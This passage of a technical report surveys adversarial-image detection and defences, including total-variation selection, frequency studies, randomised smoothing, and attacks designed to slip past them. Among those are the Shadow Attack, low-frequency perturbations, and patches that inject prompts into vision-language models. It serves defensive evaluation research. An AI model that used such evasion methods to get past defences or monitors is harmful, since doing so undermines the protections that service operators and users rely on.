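Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, measured the outputs of a network's convolutional filters instead of the image's pixels. These small filters slide across the image, and the output of each is itself a kind of image. Li and Li recorded the extremes, percentiles and principal-component weights of these outputs, and used them in a chain of simple classifiers to detect attacked images layer by layer. They tested the chain on ImageNet photographs of everyday objects and scenes, attacked with an optimisation method called L-BFGS. It classified 83.4% of the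 images correctly with the network AlexNet and 90.7% with the deeper VGG-16.

In AlexNet, later layers were better for telling attacked images from clean ones. Accuracy using a single layer rose steadily from 57.5% for the earliest layer tested to 79% for the last. VGG-16 showed no steady rise, and its best single layer was the second one tested, at 84.1%. Attacked images also had smaller extreme responses than clean ones in AlexNet's first layer. Li and Li suggest that the attack worked by weakening strong signals from the original picture. If so, the perturbation does more than add roughness to an intact image.

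Carlini and Wagner retested this detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also retested detectors that train an extra network to spot attacks, and one that relies on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The table gives results for fixed attacks.

| Signal | Dataset | Attacked images detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra network that sees the image | CIFAR-10 | 70% | 40% |
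| Extra network that sees inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 28% |
| Filter statistics, first layer only | MNIST | 62% | 37% |
| Filter statistics, first layer only | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 40% |
| Varying answers under dropout | MNIST | 75% | not stated |
| Varying answers under dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | not stated |

The filter-statistics chain, with all its stages, flagged 92% of the clean digits and 98% of the clean CIFAR-10 images. The comparison isn't quite fair to Li and Li, since both the attack and the datasets had changed. But the detector that uses inner layers had caught 99% of simpler attacks on the same dataset, so the choice of attack matters a great deal. Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report how many attacks a detector catches when it flags only 1% of clean images.

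The dropout detector was the hardest to evade. It measures how much the network's answers vary over many randomised runs, rather than any property of the image itself. An attacker who optimised against many random versions at once still evaded it 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 this took changes nearly five times as large. Carlini and Wagner rated defences that operate directly on pixel values much lower. These gave reasonable protection against weak attacks on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 even weak attacks often defeated them. TV is also computed directly from pixel values, and it is simpler than most of the statistics in those defences.

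*Efficient detection of adversarial images* (Yadav, Mundra and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that makes several random copies of an image. For each copy, it randomly changes some of the image's weights on the later principal components, rebuilds the image and classifies it. If any copy gets a different label from the input, the detector flags the input as attacked. The method relies on attacked images often lying close to the boundary between two classes, where a small random change may alter the label. The copies also cause false alarms. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of changing the label of a clean image, twenty copies would flag about 18% of clean images. Unlike TV selection, this method compares the copies by the classifier's labels rather than by their smoothness.

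### A detector that adjusts for texture

The best detection figures come from Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*. Their detector subtracts from each pixel the average of its surroundings and divides the result by the local contrast. These values roughly follow a bell curve in the clean photograph they show, but not in the attacked versions. The detector summarises the values, and the products of neighbouring ones, in 18 numbers per image. For each dataset, the researchers trained a simple classifier on these numbers from 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images attacked with PGD.

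They then tested the detector on PGD, the one-step attack, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The budget for the first two was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03, or nearly eight levels, on the colour datasets. The detector caught every attacked image except 2% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's attack on Tiny-ImageNet. It also flagged 1.9% of clean images on MNIST, 2.0% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on Tiny-ImageNet.

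These results are good evidence that common attacks leave statistical traces in photographs. They are weaker evidence for TV, because the detector divides by local contrast and TV does not. Doubling the contrast of the cat's fur would double its TV but leave the normalised values nearly the same. The detector can therefore notice an odd pattern in fur without mistaking high-contrast fur for an attack. Kherchouche and colleagues also report no attack designed to evade the detector. Their white-box tests target the classifier and the denoising step that follows detection.

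Even a false-alarm rate of 2% can be a problem when attacks are rare. If ten out of 10,000 images are attacked, a detector that catches all ten and flags 2% of the others raises about 210 alarms, of which about 200 are false.

### Whether perturbations are high-frequency

A common argument for smoothing is that perturbations are high-frequency noise. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, and a wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats over a given distance. A gradual change in brightness consists mostly of low frequencies, while a checkerboard with one-pixel squares has the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent.

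Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, studied how networks react to added noise of different frequencies. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, such noise isn't fitted to the model. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, therefore took the gradients that guide a PGD attack, averaged them over each dataset, and split them into frequencies. The attack budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. The gradients lay towards the high frequencies on ordinary CIFAR-10 models and in the low and middle range on the other two datasets. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers switched to a different network or shrank the larger images, so they attribute it to the data.

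Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, also moved the gradients towards lower frequencies on CIFAR-10. When Maiya and colleagues confined the attack to one frequency at a time, high frequencies did the most damage to ordinary CIFAR-10 models, while low frequencies did the most damage to adversarially trained ones. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, similarly reports from other work that adversarial training makes a model harder to fool with high-frequency perturbations but more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. A defender who put TV selection in front of an adversarially trained model might therefore face attacks with less of the roughness that TV measures.

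Maiya and colleagues think researchers assumed that perturbations must be high-frequency because people can't see them. They add that the early success of blurring and JPEG compression, mostly in experiments on CIFAR-10, strengthened this belief. Their own evidence is also incomplete, because it comes from gradients rather than finished perturbations. Under a per-pixel budget, the attacker usually keeps only the sign of the gradient. A gradient that passes smoothly from slightly negative to slightly positive then becomes an abrupt jump from −ε to +ε, which adds high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this effect in their own low-frequency attacks. The perturbation that reaches the defender may therefore be rougher than the gradient it came from.

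Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, emphasise that the harmful frequencies differ between types of model. They removed all frequencies above a cut-off from clean and attacked images, then raised the cut-off step by step. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was almost the same on clean and attacked images when only the lowest frequencies remained. As the cut-off rose, accuracy on the attacked images climbed to about 40% and then fell to zero, so the harmful part of these perturbations was in the middle and high frequencies. For vision transformers, which divide an image into tiles and relate them to one another, accuracy was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on clean ones when the cut-off was near the bottom of the range.

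Attacks on vision-language models that use tiles, such as LLaVA-1.5-7B, might also rely on lower frequencies and so add less roughness. This is a guess, because Chen, Yang and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

The two papers seem to disagree about convolutional networks on Tiny-ImageNet, where Maiya and colleagues found low and middle frequencies and the 2025 study found middle and high ones. Part of the difference may come from the measurements. Chen, Yang and colleagues also found the largest differences between the average spectra of 1,000 clean and attacked images at middle and high frequencies, but they measured those differences as ratios. Suppose a photograph has a strength of 100 at a low frequency and 1 at a high frequency. A perturbation with a strength of 1 at both, and phases unrelated to the photograph's, raises the strength at the low frequency by 0.005% and at the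 high one by about 41%. The ratio makes the perturbation look like high-frequency noise although it is equally strong at both. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) calls the findings in this field contradictory, and cites recent work in which attacks on low and high frequencies together were more effective.

### Why frequency does not determine total variation

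On a flat image, the TV a wave adds is proportional to its frequency, because each cycle along a row raises the values by twice the wave's amplitude and lowers them by the same amount. A wave with an amplitude of eight levels therefore adds 32 levels to the TV of a 224-pixel row if it fits into the row once, and about 900 if it fits 28 times, even though the per-pixel budget is the same.

With several waves, TV also depends on how they line up. Take a row of 224 pixels in which one pixel is 100 levels brighter than all the others. Its TV is 200 levels. This spike contains every frequency in equal strength. If we keep those strengths but shift the waves against one another at random, the whole row becomes noise with a standard deviation of about 6.7 levels. The TV of this noise is about 1,700 levels, more than eight times that of the spike, although the two rows have the same frequency content.

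Squared TV doesn't have this problem. It is a weighted sum of the squared strengths of the frequencies, with the largest weights on the high frequencies, so it comes to 20,000 for both rows if we count the two ends of each row as neighbours. Frequency studies are therefore more informative about squared TV than about ordinary TV. In a photograph, as calculated earlier, the same perturbation adds much less TV to fur than to a plain wall.

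### Clean skies, faces, foliage and text

Clean images can also differ from one another in TV by far more than an attack adds. The table illustrates this with four made-up images, each with 224 by 224 pixels and three colour channels. The attack moves every value up or down by eight levels at random. The printed page has dark grey letters on off-white paper, so its values stay between 0 and 255 after the attack.

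| Image | Differences between neighbouring values | Clean TV | Attacked TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | half are 0, half are 1 level | 590 | 9,700 |
| Face | 3 levels | 3,500 | 11,200 |
| Foliage | 20 levels | 23,500 | 23,500 |
| Printed page | nine in ten are 0, one in ten is 230 levels | 27,000 | 35,500 |

The attack raises the sky's TV about sixteenfold, but the attacked sky still has less than half the TV of the clean foliage. A detector with a threshold of 9,000 would catch all four attacks but would also flag the clean foliage and the clean page. If the four kinds of image were equally common, the false-alarm rate would be 50%. A threshold of 28,000 would remove the falsealarms, but the detector would then catch only the attacked page and miss three attacks in four.

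Setting a different threshold for each kind of image would separate the clean and attacked skies, faces and pages in this example. But to pick the right threshold, the defender has to know what the image shows, and the attack is designed to make the model get that wrong. Different thresholds also wouldn't help with foliage, where the random changes don't affect the expected TV.

TV selection needs no threshold, so differences in TV among clean images don't cause false alarms. But it also can't use the extra roughness of the attacked sky, because all the copies share it.

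### Averages and single images

Across the four images, the attack raises average TV by 46%, from about 13,700 to 20,000. A study with enough images of these kinds would easily detect this difference, but a randomly drawn attacked image has higher TV than a randomly drawn clean one only 66% of the time, counting a tie as half. This percentage is the AUROC, the measure Hendrycks and Gimpel used, and it is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to their 92%. With a budget of one level, average TV rises by 3.5% and the AUROC is 56%.

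Some differences between clean and attacked images are visible only in groups. Li and Li compared 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs with 4,000 attacked ones in a late layer of VGG-16. Along the main components, the attacked images lay closer to the centre than the clean ones. Many clean images also lie near the centre, though, and Li and Li note that any single attacked point looks like a normal one.

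They did find a difference in the late components that could separate individual attacked images from clean ones. Some attacked images lay five or ten standard deviations from the mean, and a classifier built on these components was right more than 99% of the time. They abandoned the classifier because the late components of that layer hardly affect the network's answer, so an attacker who knew about it could remove the traces and keep the attack.

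An attack can make an image look more normal to a detector than the original does. One detector that Carlini and Wagner tested uses the network's last hidden layer to estimate how typical an image is of the class the network assigns to it. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image scored as more typical than its original 80% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner could make that comparison because they had both versions of every image, but a defender receives only one. An image with a TV of 23,500 could be clean or attacked foliage, and the defender can't tell which from TV alone.

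## Tests against attacks that ignore the defence

Testing whether a defence restores the right answers requires attacking a model, adding the defence and counting the correct answers. Roughness statistics alone can't show this. Searches found no published defence that makes noisy copies and passes on the one with the least TV, either for image classifiers or for multimodal models, which take both images and text. Such a defence may still exist, but the searches found only tests of related methods, not of the rule itself.

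### Defences that make several copies

Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) tested three defences on eight multimodal models in *Comparative Analysis of Inference-Time Defense Methods for Multimodal Large Language Models*, an earlier version of their audit. Only one defence, the five-copy voting method SmoothVLM, changes the image. The earlier version says each pixel in a copy has a 50% chance of being blacked out, while the audit describes the Gaussian noise mentioned earlier. In both versions, the model receives all five copies and TV isn't used. The researchers didn't test giving the model a single randomly chosen copy.

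One set of attacks used 100 rounds of PGD with a budget of 16/255 against the image encoder of one model, InternVL2.5-8B-MPO. SmoothVLM raised that model's share of harmless responses from 84.2% to 91.2%. It helped three other models and made two slightly worse. But with SmoothVLM in place, all eight models refused at least 99.2% of 500 ordinary questions. These results are hard to reconcile, because InternVL2.5-4B refused every ordinary question, yet 11% of its responses to the attacks counted as harmful. A keyword search was used to classify responses as harmful or as refusals, and the later audit examines that scoring method. The figures are therefore weak evidence even for voting.

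*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) describes a defence that uses 32 versions of each image, including the original, 16 versions with random cropping, scaling and flipping, and six with random noise of strength 0.1. The defence uses the model's internal features for these versions to compute a correction, then classifies the corrected features. *SmoothGuard* groups the model's answers into clusters. Neither method compares the copies by roughness, but both already produce the copies needed for TV selection. Their developers could test TV selection by adding one line of code to compute TV and a column of results.

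### Rebuilding an image from half its pixels

The most similar defence with detailed results is the three-step TV reconstruction method that Chuan Guo and three colleagues describe in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*.

1. Drop each pixel value at random with a probability of 0.5.
2. Compute a smooth image that stays close to the values that remain.
3. Pass the new image to the classifier.

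For the second step, let x be the incoming image and X a random pattern of zeros and ones. The defence looks for the image z that minimises

‖(1 − X) ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV₂(z).

The symbol ⊙ means that the two patterns are multiplied value by value, and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares. The first part therefore measures how far z departs from the remaining values, and λ is 0.03. (The text describes the values with X = 1 as the ones to keep, but the formula gives weight to those with X = 0. Nicolae and colleagues repeat the formula in this form. With a probability of 0.5, both readings keep half the values on average.)

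TV₂ also differs slightly from ordinary TV. For each pair of neighbouring rows, it takes the square root of the summed squared differences, and it does the same for neighbouring columns. The 3 by 3 patch with the raised centre scores 0.4, the same as under ordinary TV, but the checkerboard scores only 0.69 instead of 1.2. TV₂ therefore penalises a pattern spread over the whole image less than ordinary TV does, while penalising a single dot equally.

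It is still strict enough to remove a random perturbation from a flat image. The earlier calculation used a flat 224 by 224 colour image with every value moved up or down by eight levels. If z keeps the whole perturbation, the first part of the formula is 0 and the second is about 26.7. If z is the original flat image, the first part is about 8.6 and the second is 0. The flat image has the lower total, so it is the better solution of the two. By comparison, the smoothest of ten noisy copies cancelled 0.45% of the same perturbation.

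In an example from Guo and colleagues, reconstruction removes almost all of the perturbation from the background of a photograph but also changes the more detailed areas. They expected those changes to do limited harm because the changes were not designed to fool the network.

### Accuracy by attack

Guo and colleagues tested the defence on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies 76% of clean images correctly. They used four attacks. FGSM is the one-step sign attack described earlier, and I-FGSM repeats the step. DeepFool moves an image across an approximation of the nearest boundary between classes. CW-L2 is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which Guo and colleagues scaled up to the strength they wanted. They measured strength as the size of the perturbation divided by the size of the image, where size is the square root of the summed squares. This ratio is 0.06 in the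 results below, which is a typical change of nearly eight levels for an image with values around 0.5.

In the first experiment, Guo and colleagues attacked the ordinary network and then added a defence in front of it. Without a defence, FGSM succeeded on 80% to 90% of the images and the other attacks on nearly all. With TV reconstruction, the network classified 30% to 40% of the attacked images correctly. When its predictions were averaged over 30 random crops instead, it classified 40% to 60% correctly. They point out that the network had already seen random crops in training, which may explain part of the difference.

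They then retrained the network on images transformed in the same way. When they tested the retrained networks on the old attacked images, accuracy rose sharply. But the networks had now been trained on smooth images, and the perturbations had been designed for the original network, so either difference could have contributed to the improvement. Separating the two effects requires attacking the retrained network itself, which they did in a later experiment. The attacker in that experiment still didn't know about the transformation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including results for image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small pieces of clean photographs.

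| Attack on the retrained network | TV reconstruction | Random crops | Image quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.29 | 65.41 | 69.66 |
| FGSM | 31.37 | 49.52 | 39.55 |
| I-FGSM | 40.99 | 43.89 | 33.22 |
| DeepFool | 44.69 | 44.92 | 34.54 |
| CW-L2 | 48.41 | 41.06 | 30.51 |

TV reconstruction has the best result against CW-L2, but random crops do better against the other three attacks, though only slightly better against DeepFool. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that TV reconstruction and quilting outperformed the other transformations once the model had been trained on transformed images, but these figures do not support so general a claim. The review also notes that TV reconstruction slows the model down because it solves a new optimisation problem for every input. TV selection would avoid this optimisation.

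Even after retraining, the defence lowers accuracy on clean images from 76% to about 66%. Suppose the ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong and the network with TV reconstruction gets 41% of them right, its average over the four attacks. The defence then increases the total number of correct answers only if attackers have altered more than about 19% of the incoming images. A defender who fears a few very serious errors might accept this, but a photo-sorting service probably wouldn't.

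Guo and colleagues could also make several reconstructions of each image, because each new random pattern X gives a slightly different one. They averaged the predictions for ten reconstructions and gave this average the same weight as the prediction for a quilted image. With ResNet-50, adding the reconstructions to quilting raised accuracy on clean images from 70.07% to 72.38%, but barely changed accuracy against the old attacks (65.45% to 65.70% for FGSM, 64.11% to 63.99% for CW-L2). Guo and colleagues didn't try classifying only the smoothest reconstruction.

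They conclude that randomness is particularly important for a strong defence, since the randomised transformations did better than JPEG compression and coarser pixel values. But those transformations differ in much more than randomness. A better comparison would have been a version of TV reconstruction that always drops the same pixels, which they didn't include. *Adversarial Defense via Data Dependent Activation Function and Total Variation Minimization* points to another intended advantage of such transformations, that an attacker can't easily compute gradients through them. These experiments couldn't test that advantage, because an attacker who ignores the defence never tries to compute those gradients. Later adaptive attacks broke the defence.

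### What a perfect choice could gain

Work from 2019 on test-time diffusion suggests how much a good selection rule might help. The method smooths an image in steps, and the number of steps can differ from image to image. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 83.6% when the number of steps for each image was chosen using the right answer, which a real defender doesn't have. That gain of 11.4 percentage points is the most that any rule choosing among the same smoothed versions could achieve, including one based on TV.

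This ceiling may also be misleadingly high. Suppose a model has lost all useful information and guesses at random among ten classes, independently for each of ten versions of an image. At least one guess will be right 65% of the time, so somebody who knew the answer could select that version and report 65% accuracy, even though no version is cleaner than the others. Real predictions for versions of one image are much less independent, but the same effect can account for part of the gain.

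TV would be a particularly poor substitute for the right answer here. As with blurred copies, the least-TV rule would favour the heaviest smoothing, so it would pick the largest permitted number of steps for nearly every image, which amounts to a fixed setting.

*DiffCAP* (2025) describes a stopping rule that doesn't need the right answer. The method gradually adds random noise to the image and compares the model's internal representations of successive noisy versions. It stops when two are similar enough, then passes the image to a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. A small amount of noise changes the representation of an attacked image considerably, so a stable representation may mean that the attack no longer works. The paper reports better results than existing defences on six datasets and three vision-language models. Least TV couldn't replace this rule either, because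 it would nearly always favour stopping before any noise was added.

### Patches and objects

Roughness is more useful when the attacker can change only one part of the image. Work from 2023 applies TV block by block to remove adversarial patches. *Adversarial Defense via Data Dependent Activation Function and Total Variation Minimization* describes related earlier work that cuts the input into pieces, denoises each one and reassembles the image.

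The four invented images from the previous section show why blocks help. Neighbouring values differ by an average of 20 levels in the foliage and 23 on the printed page, but by 85 in a patch of independent random values. A defender who treats every block with an average difference above 50 levels removes the patch and leaves all four clean images intact. But on a real page, a block full of small print may well exceed 50 levels, and its text would be lost. The attacker can also stay below the limit by narrowing the range of values again. With a quarter of the range, the average difference in the patch drops to 21 levels, less than on the clean page.

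*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* reports an experiment that provides a useful check on whether TV indicates which treatment works. The researchers took 300 images with patches that had successfully attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B, a larger relative of the model in Chen and colleagues' main tests. They then altered a random share of the pixels inside the patch by setting them to zero, exchanging their colour channels, or replacing them with random colours. Of the three treatments, only setting enough pixels to zero consistently stopped the attack.

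Blacking out pixels wouldn't necessarily have made the patch smoother. In a patch of independent, uniformly random values, the average difference between neighbours is one third of the pixel range, and replacing half of the pixels with new random colours doesn't change it. Setting half of them to zero doesn't change it either, because the new edges between black and coloured pixels make up for the pairs that are now both black. Setting only a fifth of them to zero raises it by 12%. Real patches aren't pure random noise, so their TV would behave somewhat differently. In this simple case, though, the least-TV rule would not favour a half-blackened patch over one with new random colours, even though blacking out pixels was the treatment that worked reliably.

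The opposite problem is that smoothing can damage the object in the picture. The 2024 paper on entropy models mentioned earlier uses object-aware TV denoising, in which a mask limits the loss of useful detail. The ten-point drop in clean accuracy with plain TV reconstruction shows why that might be worthwhile. But the defender has to make the mask from an image that may already have been attacked, and a mask that protects the object from smoothing also protects any perturbation on it.

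### What a fixed attack can show

Tests with fixed attacks have some value. *Beyond False Stability* (2026), which proposes a way to decide when a defence should intervene, gives the usual reasoning that attackers can download a public model such as CLIP and prepare images against it, but may not know which defence a particular service has added. Its tests therefore use fixed attacks on CLIP. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who spreads the same altered picture across many websites, but much less so for one who targets a single service and has time to experiment.

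Accuracy under a fixed attack is an upper limit on accuracy against an attacker who knows about the defence, because that attacker can reuse any perturbation that still works after the defence has treated the image. When a perturbation stops working, the attacker may find a better one within the same budget. Low accuracy under a fixed attack is therefore enough to reject a defence, but high accuracy does not show that the defence would withstand an informed attacker.

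A test also has to show that the attack works without the defence. Nutfullin and colleagues used perturbations made for one InternVL model on all eight of their models. Two Qwen3-VL models gave harmless responses to all the perturbations without any defence, probably because the perturbations failed to transfer. The researchers sensibly left those two models out when judging SmoothVLM.

Another of their experiments used a fixed attack, though they describe it as a preliminary look at an adaptive adversary. They attacked two models directly, with full access to the image encoder, but optimised the perturbation without the defence and added the defence afterwards. The sample was also very small. The attack worked on five of 20 images for one model and on none for the other. One of the defences stopped all five successful attacks, but if such attacks are independent, this result is still compatible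 with a defence that stops only 55% of them.

Even a large and careful test doesn't show why a defence works. In the main tests of Chen and colleagues, their method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's captioning score on attacked COCO photographs from 14.95 to 101.94, recovering 87% of the loss from the attack. The strongest competing defence reached 91.84. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, their method scored 42.42% and the competitor 34.14%, compared with 10.92% without a defence. Their method relies on shifting the picture, which hardly changes TV. A defence that selects copies by TV could likewise score well because of its noise alone, so its tests need a randomly chosen copy as a control.

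### The missing comparison

In a suitable experiment, the experimenter would make ten noisy copies of every clean and attacked image, using fresh noise of the same strength for each copy. They would then run the model on each copy and record its answer along with the copy's TV. These records are enough to compare all the rules in the table.

| Answer that counts | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
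| Smoothest copy | the TV selection rule |
| Average over all ten copies | what a randomly chosen copy would achieve |
| Roughest copy | whether the order by TV matters at all |
| Copy with the weakest noise | whether TV only measures the strength of the noise |
| Majority vote | whether the discarded copies were useful |
| Any correct copy | the most that a perfect choice could achieve |

The experimenter should also run the model on the original input, to see how much the noise achieves by itself. Suppose accuracy on attacked images is 5% without a defence, 40% with a random copy and 40.2% with the smoothest copy. If a paper reported only the first and last figures, readers would credit TV selection with a gain of about 35 points, although selection could have contributed at most 0.2 points.

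Testing on clean images as well helps show whether the gain is specific to attacks. If the smoothest copy beats a random one by two points on both attacked and clean images, it is probably just easier to recognise. If it gains two points only on attacked images, the result supports the assumption behind the rule. If the copy with the weakest noise does as well as the smoothest one, the defender doesn't need TV, because the defender generated the noise and already knows its strength.

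The earlier calculation predicts a very small effect for random perturbations on a flat image. By symmetry, the roughest of ten copies reinforces the perturbation by about as much as the smoothest cancels. With a budget of eight levels, the difference between the two is 0.07 levels. An effect this small may not change any answers, and if it does, detecting it would take many images. Suppose the model is right on one of these two copies and wrong on the other for 10% of images. An experiment would then need about 7,800 images to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. With the 50,000 test images that Guo and colleagues list for ImageNet, the smallest difference detectable with the same reliability is about 0.4 points.

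A null result would be more convincing if the same code could detect an effect where one should exist. The experimenter could run it on the earlier example of masked copies of a plain image with a rough patch, where the smoothest copy should do much better than a random one. If it does, and the ten noisy copies still show no difference between the smoothest and a random choice, the experimenter can be fairly confident that the smoothness of a noisy copy carries little information about whether the attack has survived.

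## Attacks that keep the image smooth

The earlier calculations showed that some perturbations add no roughness to an image, but they could not show whether any of these would fool a model. Researchers have since designed attacks to be smooth, and many of them work.

"Smooth" means different things for different attacks. Some limit the TV of the perturbation and some limit its frequencies, while others only keep the attacked image about as smooth as the original. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that the field has no established measure of how smooth a perturbation is, and proposes two. One measures how much the perturbation changes under increasing amounts of blur, since blurring changes a smooth pattern little. The attack papers rarely give the TV of their images, so most TV figures below are estimates made for this report.

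### A penalty on roughness

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, attacked image classifiers with a method they call the Shadow Attack. Instead of keeping to a fixed budget, it subtracts three penalties from the model's loss. For a clean image x and a perturbation δ, it maximises

L(x + δ) − λc · C(δ) − λtv · TV(δ) − λs · Dissim(δ),

where L is the loss and the three λ values set the weights of the penalties.

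Penalizing TV(δ), the total variation of the perturbation δ, makes the perturbation smooth. Ghiasi and colleagues use a squared form of TV and apply it to the perturbation rather than to the attacked image. This still limits how much roughness the attack can add to the image.

Brightening every pixel by 100 levels doesn't increase the TV penalty, but C(δ) rules it out. The paper describes C(δ) as a limit on the change in each colour channel's average, but the formula averages the absolute changes, so it also penalises perturbations whose ups and downs cancel. Dissim(δ) grows when the changes to red, green and blue at the same pixel differ, which would tint the picture. If the changes are equal, the attack only lightens and darkens the picture, much as a shadow does.

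No term limits how much a single pixel can change, and the perturbations can be far larger than the budgets discussed so far. They show that harmful changes can be smooth, but not that a smooth change of at most eight levels would be harmful.

The main target was randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. If enough copies agree, the defence also issues a certificate, which is a proof, up to a small probability of error, that no perturbation smaller than a given size, called the radius, changes the answer. To make the noisy copies agree on a wrong answer, the attack averages the loss over 400 of them. It can target each wrong class in turn and keep the best result.

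The attack succeeded on every image for which the defence gave an answer. A stricter version, which changes all three colours by the same amount, succeeded on 98.5%. The table compares the average radius for clean and attacked images.

| Images and noise strength | Radius, clean | Radius, attacked | Noisy copies with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 92% |
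| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 80% |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 89% |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 78% |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 74% |

On CIFAR-10, the defence was on average more confident about the attacked images than about the clean ones. Ghiasi and colleagues write that this holds across their settings, but their ImageNet figures show it only for the weakest noise, where the difference is tiny. They tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet photograph, so they may have missed some larger certified radii. The certificates are technically correct, since no small change to the attacked image would alter the answer, but that answer is wrong because the attacker had already made a large change to the clean image.

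The last column, which is not from the paper, converts the average radius into the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. It uses the standard formula for these certificates, radius = σ · z, where σ is the noise strength and Φ(z) equals that share. This column matters more for TV selection than the radii do. On ImageNet with noise of 0.25, about 89% of the noisy copies of a typical attacked image get the same wrong answer. Of ten copies, about one might be classified correctly, and TV selection would pick it only if it were also the smoothest. Ghiasi and colleagues optimised the attack against the noise as well as the model, so the result reflects both the attack's smoothness and the attacker's knowledge of the noise.

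They also attacked networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method whose certificates cover small changes to every pixel. In the group of smaller networks certified for changes of up to two levels, 42% of clean CIFAR-10 images on average received the right answer with a certificate. After the attack, 46% received a wrong answer with a certificate. With certificates for eight levels, the figures were 28% and 33%. (The text of the paper puts the success at two levels at roughly 15%, which doesn't match its table.)

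### Perturbations made of low frequencies

Chuan Guo, who helped develop the TV reconstruction defence tested earlier, soon worked on attacks that might get past such defences. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet photographs but restricted it to low frequencies, which are gradual changes between light and dark. With only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, the attack can adjust 2,352 numbers instead of 150,528.

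| Frequencies allowed in each direction | Attack success | Typical change (levels) | Estimated TV added to a flat image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1.3 | 1,800 |
| Lowest eighth | 100% | 2.1 | 450 |
| Lowest sixteenth | 95.5% | 3.2 | 340 |
| Lowest thirty-second | 56.0% | 3.2 | 170 |

The typical change is the square root of the average squared error reported in the paper. The TV estimates assume that the perturbation looks like random noise with its strength spread evenly over the permitted frequencies. Under that assumption, the attacker can remove three quarters of the roughness without making the attack less successful, but must make the changes 58% larger. These larger changes still alter a typical pixel by only about two levels.

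Smooth perturbations are even harder for TV selection to cancel than rough ones. In the earlier flat-image calculation, the smoothest copy cancels a share of a weak perturbation that is proportional to the perturbation's squared TV divided by its squared size. With ten copies, that share is about 0.5% for coin-toss changes and about 0.01% for a perturbation from the lowest eighth of the frequencies. The Shadow Attack penalises squared TV, so it reduces how much of the perturbation selection could cancel.

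Guo, Frank and Weinberger also added random noise, not fitted to any model, to 1,000 photographs. At equal size, noise from about the lowest eighth of the frequencies changed the classifier's prediction most often, and noise from the full range changed it least often. The smoother noise therefore did more harm even without an attacker.

Smoothness also helps attackers who can only send images to a model and read its answers. The boundary attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it step by step towards the original, using random noise to find each step. Using low-frequency noise, which is smooth, cut the median number of queries needed to reach a set image quality from 4,020 with unrestricted noise to 1,128. With JPEG compression or coarser pixel values in front of the model, the unrestricted attack made no progress. The low-frequency version still succeeded within 30,000 queries,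 with a typical change of about eight levels, even though the attacker didn't know which defence was in use.

These results left open whether the low frequencies matter or whether any smaller search space would work. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, compared attacks confined to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, each with the same number of components. The low-frequency attack always did better than the others. They removed the other frequencies after the last step of the attack as well as during it, so the finished perturbation was low-frequency, as was the gradient used to compute it.

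Their targets included the four best defences from a 2017 competition, each of which put a preprocessing step in front of a classifier trained on attacked images. One used a trained denoiser, another used the random resizing and padding described earlier, the third used a mixture of shifts, zooms, rotations and shears, and the fourth used a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its surroundings. The budget was 16 levels for untargeted attacks. Low-frequency perturbations got past these defences far more often than unrestricted ones did. Against the denoiser, which had won the competition, they succeeded as often as against the classifier without it.

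The perturbations in this comparison were computed using the classifier alone, so they were not adapted to the preprocessing. That makes the result worse for the defences, because the attacker only had to favour low frequencies in general.

However, "low-frequency" covers a wide range. In many of these experiments, the attack kept the lowest 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction. Random noise in that band still has about half the TV of unfiltered noise of the same strength. In the narrowest band tested, 32 frequencies, it has about 14%.

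Sharma and colleagues found no such advantage against ordinary classifiers. When the attacker had full access to an undefended network, the low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted one. They conclude that the defences had removed much of the weakness to rough perturbations but not the weakness to smooth ones.

### Smoothing the direction of attack

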